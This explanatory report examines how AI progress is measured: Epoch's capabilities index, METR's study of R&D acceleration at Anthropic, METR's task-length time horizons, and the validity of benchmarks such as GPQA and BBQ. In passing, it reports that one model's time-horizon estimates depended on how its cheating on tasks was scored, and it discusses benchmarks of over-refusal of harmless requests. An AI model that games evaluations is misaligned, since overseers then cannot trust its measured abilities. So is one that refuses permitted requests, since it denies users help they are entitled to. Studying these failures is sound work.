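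New benchmarks also make scores at the top of the scale less certain. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results show that a test is very hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. Few other tests separate the most capable models, so an error in the estimated difficulty of a new benchmark affects their scores, and whether the trend appears to have changed depends on those scores.

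Epoch re-estimates every model's score when it adds data, so a score can change without a retest. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. That difference equals about ten days of progress and would matter only in a close ranking. Scores can change more when Epoch corrects an answer key or adds a group of benchmarks in a new field. It is safest to take all the scores for a trend from the same edition.

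### METR's study of Anthropic

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months, and a public index leaves those models out. METR included them for one company, Anthropic, where its staff worked with internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

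Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the effort as equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and Anthropic's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result varies considerably with how METR calculates it.

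| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with Anthropic's newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

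The confidence interval is well above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of method, and some defensible methods yield an increase of only 10%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic sped up than that its speed doubled.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR had inside access only at Anthropic, so the comparison also omits any unreleased models from other companies.

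The estimate depends heavily on three models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with training runs that ended between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), adding new unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that they also rule out the more modest claim that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at the old pace. The public models alone would allow that claim, but the internal models continue the steeper trend.

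Including internal models means that anyone who repeats METR's calculation with another company's data would need to date every model in the same way. Suppose a chart dates older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of training, three months before they could have been released. If scores rise 15 points a year, this would make the newest models look almost 4 points further ahead of the trend than they are.

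METR also warns that AECI covers well-specified tasks, which a program or language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that "messy" work may not have sped up as much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects more broadly that projections from ECI scores greatly overestimate how well AI performs on real research tasks.

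The study contradicts what Anthropic had told the public in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but Anthropic has promised extra safeguards once AI doubles its pace, so it matters a great deal whether the company reports reaching 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models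 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### AI assistance or rising inputs

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2, so without AI assistance Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

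In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little thought. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company might develop models only about twice as fast. If half of development time goes into experiments and training runs that AI can't shorten, and the other half becomes 12 times faster, the whole process becomes 1.8 times faster.

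METR based its explanation of the acceleration mainly on ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that in METR's view none of these could explain why it lasted.

Sceptics put more weight on rising inputs. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee, describes the reactions of critics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some complained of a lack of rigour, largely because of the redactions. Others observed that Anthropic's progress seems to come from compute spending that is growing even faster than the progress itself. Holtz and Krier work for Anthropic's competitors but wrote in a personal capacity.

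Ho and colleagues' finding that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute helps to assess this objection. Ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units, or 9 points on the index, so a company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year gains the same number of points every year. Its spending can grow enormously while its trend stays straight, and the trend bends upwards only if compute starts growing by a larger factor.

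Their central estimates imply that better algorithms add 0.3 units a year and that compute, growing about 4.4-fold a year, adds the other 0.25. To double the total pace through training compute alone, compute would have to grow nearly 120-fold a year. The calculation is rough because the relation between ability and compute comes from a few of Meta's older Llama models and varies a lot between them, but it still makes METR's conclusion about training compute easy to believe.

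However, AI companies use compute not only for training but also for the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms and for the AI systems that assist them. Suppose Anthropic tripled its spending on experiments and AI assistants, and its pace of progress doubled. Each dollar would then buy a third less progress than before. METR could be right that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, even if the sceptics are also right that the acceleration required a steep rise in inputs.

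The acceleration may sustain itself if AI makes research more productive at a given cost, because each new model can then help build its successor faster. If keeping up the pace instead takes ever more spending, the acceleration will fade when spending levels off. Todd raises a similar doubt in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* about an apparent speed-up on agent tasks, which rested on a single data point and may have come from an increase in training compute too large to sustain.

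METR had data that bears on this question, including Anthropic's spending on AI agents over time, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can partly judge the benchmark trend for themselves, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR admits that it is asking for more trust than it would like, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

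Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Even rough yearly totals for experiment compute and spending on AI agents would let outsiders compare growth in inputs with growth in the index.

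## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. That unit is more familiar than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a gain of 15 has no obvious meaning outside the index. The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of this growth helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

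METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI agent can work on its own, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Repetition doesn't make a task longer by this measure. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 workers could each do one.

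### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time per task | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
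| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

One three-second task is to pick the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

METR first timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three testers succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On HCAST and RE-Bench,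 only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as the speed of a program. For these, METR sets a threshold based on human performance and counts any score above it as a success.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve and p is the predicted chance of success. METR fits h and β to the model's successes and failures. This is the logistic curve for a single benchmark, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that METR takes the difficulty from human times. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

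### What the curve predicts for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times as long as 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% means that the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. With task length in doublings, the steepness is therefore

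β = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405

A 16-hour task lasts 960 minutes, which is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Multiplying 1.73 by 0.405 gives 0.70, so the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(0.70)), or 33%. At 95% success the odds are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.944. Dividing that by 0.405 gives 7.3, so the 95% horizon is 7.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or just under two minutes.

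Someone could therefore describe the same model as able to do five-hour or two-minute tasks, depending on how often it has to succeed. But the two-minute figure is much less certain because it depends on the shape of the curve far from the middle. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human time. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, that curve would predict 10% success on a 16-hour task and a 95% horizon of 21 minutes. It would also predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, far above the 27 minutes METR estimated for this model.

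Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to confidently measure horizons at success rates such as 95%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to mistakes in the tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon doesn't show which tasks fall into which group.

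### Why the published doubling times differ

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and fitted a straight line. They found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, named the new version Time Horizon 1.1, and published doubling times for both versions.

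| Period covered | Original suite (170 tasks) | Enlarged suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with the original estimates for models from before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold, so any forecast depends heavily on the choice of row and column. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite. That horizon would have to double about five more times to reach a working month of 167 hours. Models would reach it around July 2028 if the horizon doubled every 196 days, or around February 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

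Most of the difference between 196 and 89 days comes from the period each estimate covers. Horizons grew more slowly before 2024, so a line fitted to all the years averages the slower and faster growth. On the original suite alone, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109.

The new tasks account for the rest, because they lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. On the original suite, the estimate rises from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, or 5.7 doublings. On the enlarged suite, it rises from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. The models and release dates are the same, so the change of suite alone shortens the average doubling time between them by about 12%. METR thinks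 the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

Doubling times also depend on who estimates how long the tasks take humans. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect they are too short, especially for the easier problems. That would lower the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones and make the trend too steep.

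A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. On this curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs almost in a straight line elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

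This flat stretch may explain part of the fast growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025. Models crossed most of the flat stretch in less than a year, and a modest gain in ability would have been enough to lengthen the horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential. Like Epoch's index, the method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the growth to be exponential.

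The growth also has a plausible cause. Newer models seem better at noticing their mistakes and trying something else, which can get them through longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs by two OpenAI models and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had failed in 12 of 31 because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1.

It is less clear whether the recent pace will last. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that time horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers can increase spending on it very quickly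 while it is a small part of their budget, but after that only about as fast as the budget grows.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its upper limit. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the jump was real or a statistical accident.

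The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. If a model solves about half of 31 tasks, the margin of error on that share is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. Near the middle of a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, doubling the task length lowers the success rate by only about 10 points, so an 18-point error shifts the horizon by a factor of more than three. This calculation is rough because the shorter tasks also help determine the curve, but it explains why the intervals are so wide. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which varied widely depending on how cheating was treated, came from the same suite.

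Timing people on longer tasks takes many hours of work. If METR wanted four people to attempt each of 30 tasks that take a working month, the attempts would take about 20,000 hours, eight times as long as all the human attempts in the original study, and many would fail.

METR published a broader update on 20 November 2026, in which Kinniment and colleagues combine evidence from several kinds of test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. The summary also reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

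In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". Both can be true only if the bar is lower than real usefulness. METR's ratings against the bar are the better guide to progress, because METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

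The update also has an appendix on modelling an index that METR calls MCI. An index such as Epoch's avoids the cost of timing month-long tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that its unit is harder to interpret.

### Which objections affect the level and which the growth rate

Nathan Witkin and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who are among the chart's best-known critics, object between them that the tasks are unrealistic, that the human testers are few and unrepresentative, that many of the human times are estimates, and that a 50% success rate is too low a bar. METR concedes much of this. How much these objections matter depends on whether a reader wants to know how long a task AI can do today or how fast that length is growing.

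If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well. Correcting the error moves all the points on a logarithmic chart down by the same distance, so the doubling time stays the same. The growth rate changes only if the factor differs between long and short tasks.

The choice of testers mainly affects the level of the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues compared how long people took to fix real faults in METR's own software, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If those ratios held across the whole suite, Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon would fall to between 18 and 64 minutes when measured against people who know the project. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for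 an expert in their usual job, and advises readers to interpret a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

Counting only successful attempts makes tasks seem easier than they are, because it leaves out the testers who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

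That reanalysis could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Estimated times are a more serious problem for the growth rate because they are common among the long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate in place of measured times. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose the times are right for tasks of a few minutes but double the correct length for tasks of about five hours. One of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would then result from the error, and the true doubling time would be 18% longer. Such a mistake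 would change the date of a forecast without removing the trend. It would matter most for the latest models, whose horizons depend most on the long tasks.

The choice of a 50% success threshold strongly affects the length of the measured horizon but, on most of the evidence, has little effect on its growth rate. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they doubled almost equally fast, every 204 days compared with 207. Opus 4.5 seemed to be an exception, as The Decoder noted that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, but this may be partly noise. In Nguyen and Fithian's tests, curves with the same steepness for every model predicted held-out results better than METR's separate curves on 11 of 12 measures. When all models share the same steepness, their 50% and 80% horizons always grow at the same rate.

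A buyer or regulator still has to choose the success rate that fits the purpose. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it is far too low for a payroll system.

The objection that the tasks are unrealistic is the hardest to answer. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. This difference clearly affects the length of tasks that models can complete. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and models did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length. METR says performance also drops substantially when the whole result is judged by people rather than scored automatically.

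In the same study, performance improved at similar rates on the messier and the tidier tasks, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Both findings are good evidence against the claim that the growth is limited to tidy software problems. But even the messiest tasks in the original suite were scored automatically, and reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Developers may therefore be improving their models fastest on the kind of work that METR can measure. Early figures from inside companies add to this doubt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, and Naam argues that the gap between such data and forecasts based on METR's chart is widening. The November update does not resolve the question, and Matt Putz of METR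 expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

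## What a high score says about an ability

A time horizon and an exam score describe how a model did on particular tasks. Saying that the model "can reason" is a broader claim about an ability that nobody can observe directly. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, calls such an ability a construct and contrasts it with a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. High marks in arithmetic are good evidence that a model can stand in for a calculator, but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

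Construct validity therefore depends on the claim as well as on the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this as a short piece of logic:

measurement and assumptions → conclusion

Suppose a model scores 90% on an arithmetic test. We can expect it to get about 90% of similar sums right if we assume little more than that the test was a fair sample of them. Concluding that the model is good at mathematics also requires assuming that arithmetic is representative of the rest of mathematics. A pocket calculator shows that it isn't, because it is good at arithmetic but can't do most other mathematics. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the conclusion precisely, listing the assumptions it needs, looking for evidence for and against each one, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

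### The evidence for construct validity

Test makers first have to define the ability they want to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses the example of mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know whether a model is accurate enough for a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking, so a test that suits one may be useless to the other.

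The test items then have to cover the ability as defined, a requirement specialists call content validity. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, warns that a test of how well agents use tools may include only what software can easily score, such as whether a call to another program went through. An agent could do well on that test and still pick the wrong tool.

Scores should also agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If two reasoning tests rank the same models in opposite orders, they can't be measuring the same thing. A reasoning test that ranks models exactly as a vocabulary test does may be measuring vocabulary.

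Another kind of evidence is whether scores predict performance outside the test. If a medical exam measures clinical skill in models, doctors who check the models' work on real cases should find fewer mistakes from those with higher scores. This evidence takes a lot of work to collect, because someone has to measure the outcome as well as the score.

Finally, testers have to rule out shortcuts. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one of them, presumably because the correct outcome in those cases was to leave the booking alone. An agent that scores 50% on those tasks is only 12 points ahead of one that does nothing, and testers have to run a do-nothing agent to find this out.

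Ordinary skills such as reading and arithmetic can also distort a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. A model can fail a problem because it misreads the text, reasons badly or gets a multiplication wrong. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, but Bean and colleagues would build the calculator into the benchmark by having models answer with an expression that the grader evaluates. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly so as a test of logical reasoning.

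### Three claims from one GPQA score

Salaudeen and colleagues apply this approach to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that includes GPQA Diamond. Experts with PhDs answer only about 65% correctly, so a developer whose model scores higher can easily make the model sound like a scientist. Salaudeen and colleagues examine three claims that people might base on the same high score.

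| Claim about the model | Does the score support it? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | For the most part | Clear guidance on what the score means |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only in part | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
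| It has general reasoning ability at graduate level | Largely not | More types of reasoning, comparison with established reasoning tests, and tasks outside science, such as logical puzzles |

The first claim hardly goes beyond what the testers observed. Experts wrote the questions, and the claim includes both the three subjects and the format.

Dropping the words "multiple-choice" from the description of a score matters because answer options can raise the score considerably. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and can rule out two of the four options on the rest. If it guesses between the remaining two, it scores 80% on average. Without the options, it would score 60%. Partial knowledge is real knowledge, but a researcher working on an open problem doesn't have a list of four answers to choose from.

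No GPQA score, however high, is enough to establish the claim about general reasoning. That claim would be more plausible if the same model also did well on open-ended engineering problems and on puzzles that require no scientific knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues also suggest checking whether GPQA scores match results on real graduate exams. This would help more with the claim about scientific knowledge than with the claim about reasoning, because graduate exams may test the same recall as GPQA.

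The guide calls its ratings subjective, and another reader might rate the middle claim more strictly or leniently. The order of the three claims is hard to dispute, because each one includes everything in the one before it and adds more.

### How often benchmark papers provide this evidence

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to find out how often the makers give reasons to think a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the 522, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each.

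Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about 41% of the papers had a definition that specialists broadly agree on. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered any justification that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. About a third included a human baseline, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

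The missing statistics are the easiest problem to fix, since anyone with the item-level results can calculate them later. A missing definition is worse, because nobody can judge whether the items cover an ability that the authors never described.

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. A second expert coded 46 of the papers, and the two experts agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it ended too early to include Humanity's Last Exam or ARC-AGI-3.

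A benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was, so the review is evidence that justification is missing, not that many benchmarks are invalid. Bean and colleagues go further in an online summary, saying that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". Establishing that would require testing the benchmarks themselves.

### Do tests with the same label agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They gave benchmarks with similar aims a common label, such as "reasoning" or "bias". They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they compared how the two benchmarks ranked the models, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order, 0 means no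 relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

Results from capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed. But results from "reasoning" benchmarks agreed about as well with results from "knowledge" benchmarks as with one another. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers, assuming that each model had either one ability for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities improved the predictions very little when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark.

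This result means that a developer can't use a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark, by itself, to establish that reasoning improved rather than knowledge. It doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary also rise together, because older children have more of both. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and larger models tend to be better at most things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this general effect.

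Safety benchmarks agreed much less. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias, many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative. The safest model on one refusal test might rank near the bottom on another. "Safety" may cover several largely unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. If it does, a single safety score would be misleading even when every test behind it is sound.

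BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reads carelessly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched those on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers publish with a new commercial model. If a new model scores higher, it may simply be better at noticing when a question has no answer.

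In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing an answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label such as "reasoning". Tests graded by a language model formed a separate group. Two benchmarks can therefore appear to confirm each other because they ask for answers in the same way.

Some tests do well under this method. Benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, ranked models similarly to one another and in nearly the opposite order to refusal benchmarks, as their makers intended. The main patterns also held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

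### Why an exam for people may not suit a model

The written part of a driving test doesn't check whether candidates can see a pedestrian, because nearly all of them can see and a practical test follows. A text-only program could answer every written question correctly and still be unable to drive.

Professional exams rely on the same kind of assumption. A medical student who can answer difficult questions about rare diseases can almost certainly also follow a conversation, notice that two dates contradict each other and remember what a patient said ten minutes ago. The exam works because people who can answer its questions usually have these other abilities too. Models have a different mix of strengths, so a model's score isn't the same evidence about abilities the exam didn't test. Models that do very well on graduate-level questions made mistakes on Kelly and colleagues' simple prompts,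 such as counting the mugs without steam.

Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Expert mathematical reasoning also requires common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Medalists usually have these abilities to some degree, but anyone who wants to say the same of a model has to test for them.

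Exam writers choose their questions with human weaknesses in mind. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the scores don't predict how a model would do with larger numbers, which language models often handle badly. Exam writers also rarely repeat a question in different wordings, since a person who understands one version will usually understand the others. But small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so a test for models should include them. Exam writers also don't have to worry much about students memorising every past paper, but a model may have done so.

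A benchmark can also understate a model's ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format, such as a particular computer notation, which some models have trouble producing. Testers can check for this by testing the format separately or allowing another try when only the format was wrong.

A model that passes a law exam on new questions can answer legal questions of that type, which is useful in itself. But the link between passing the exam and doing the job comes from experience with people, so researchers have to establish it again for models. They may have to repeat the work for later models, because developers change their training methods.

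### When a ranking is more reliable than the scores

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable and has studied why they drove progress anyway. His work has contributed to the case for benchmarks, which is that a flawed test can still rank models correctly.

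Suppose one model can solve 70% of the problems in a field and another can solve 60%. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong and each model loses a tenth of its points, they score 63% and 54%. Both scores are too low, but the better model is still ahead. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath, since correcting its faulty problems raised all the scores and left the ranking broadly similar.

The history of ImageNet provides some support. In 2012 a neural network clearly beat other methods on this collection of labelled photographs, and the result helped start the current era of AI. Researchers could see which method was better without knowing exactly what ImageNet measured. Salaudeen and colleagues, who are otherwise wary of broad claims, agree that training methods which improve benchmark results also tend to produce better models for other tasks.

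Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when benchmark scores justify comparisons between models. The test items must be independent of the models, so the models can't have been trained on them. The items must also be independent random draws from a single population of similar problems, and there must be enough of them to keep the effect of chance small. If all these conditions hold, the scores show how the models compare on new problems from the same population.

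Tests of language models often fail to meet these conditions. If the weaker model in the example has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it scores 72% and overtakes the stronger one, provided the answer key is correct. Random selection is also rare, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used it even in part. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions because existing models got them wrong, which can put those models at a disadvantage against others.

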